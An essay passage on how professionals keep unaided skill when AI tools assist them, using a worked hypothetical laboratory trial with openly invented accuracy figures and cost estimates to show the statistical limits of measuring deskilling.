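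Professional guidance often says that a human expert should remain responsible, but doesn't explain how she should maintain the skill this requires. The British Society of Echocardiography warns in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026) that AI could deskill the people who examine hearts with ultrasound. It wants interpretation and final decisions to stay with healthcare professionals. Its main remedy for deskilling is education in data, interpreting AI models and quality assurance. That would help staff understand the tool, but they could complete all of it without measuring a heart by hand.

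Explicit requirements for unaided competence seem to be rare outside aviation. Vaishya and Vaish propose one for orthopaedic surgeons, but it is only a recommendation in a journal article, and surgeons aren't tested on it. A professional body could turn it into a rule by requiring, say, an annual test with the tool off. The body would have to decide which skills to test and what score is good enough, and few professions have the measurements to do that.

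### A laboratory that checks whether practice works

A laboratory could start collecting such measurements while it tries out a safeguard. Suppose it has 20 analysts who handle 10,000 cases a year, or 125 each per quarter. It randomly chooses ten of them to judge one in five of their cases before seeing the tool's output. Software picks those cases at random so that nobody can choose the easy ones. The other ten analysts see the tool's output from the start on every case.

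For some cases, the laboratory can compare each analyst's first answer with the tool's. Agreement doesn't prove that the answer is correct, because both might have made the same mistake. When the answers differ, a third person who knows neither can examine the evidence, which may reveal errors by the tool as well as by the analyst.

The laboratory also measures unaided accuracy by giving all 20 analysts ten cases with known answers each quarter, with the tool off. It keeps the difficulty the same and records how long each case takes to see whether people have started to hurry. It tests everyone once before the trial begins. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 cases, and all the numbers are invented.

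| Quarter | Judge-first group | Tool-first group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 80% | 81% |
| 1 | 82% | 78% |
| 2 | 77% | 79% |
| 3 | 81% | 74% |
| 4 | 78% | 75% |

A manager who looked only at the second quarter might abandon the trial, because the judge-first group has dropped by five points and fallen behind the other group. But the standard error of a difference between two quarters is almost six points, so the drop means very little. Averaging the four quarters gives a steadier picture:

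judge-first group: 79.5% − 80% = −0.5 points

tool-first group: 76.5% − 81% = −4.5 points

estimated benefit of judging first = −0.5 − (−4.5) = 4 points

Even this estimate has a standard error of about six points, so judging first may have done nothing. Pooling results from ten similar laboratories would reduce the standard error to about two points, just enough to distinguish a four-point benefit from chance. The laboratories would need still more cases if analysts differed widely in how they responded to judging first. Results for individuals would be even less reliable because each analyst has only 40 test cases a year. If a manager ranked analysts by score, the order would mostly reflect luck.

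The test cases would also give the tool-first group some practice, which could hide part of the benefit. The laboratory could limit this by withholding the answers until the end of the year, but analysts would learn more if they saw the answers immediately.

If judging first adds an hour to a case, the ten analysts who do it would each spend about 12 working days a year on it. At €400 a day, that would cost about €50,000 a year in total. If each test case takes two hours, testing all 20 analysts would cost another €80,000 a year, plus the expense of making the cases. Testing whether the safeguard works would therefore cost more than the safeguard itself. Laboratories could reduce the cost by sharing test cases, and once they had a clear answer, they could test each analyst much less often.
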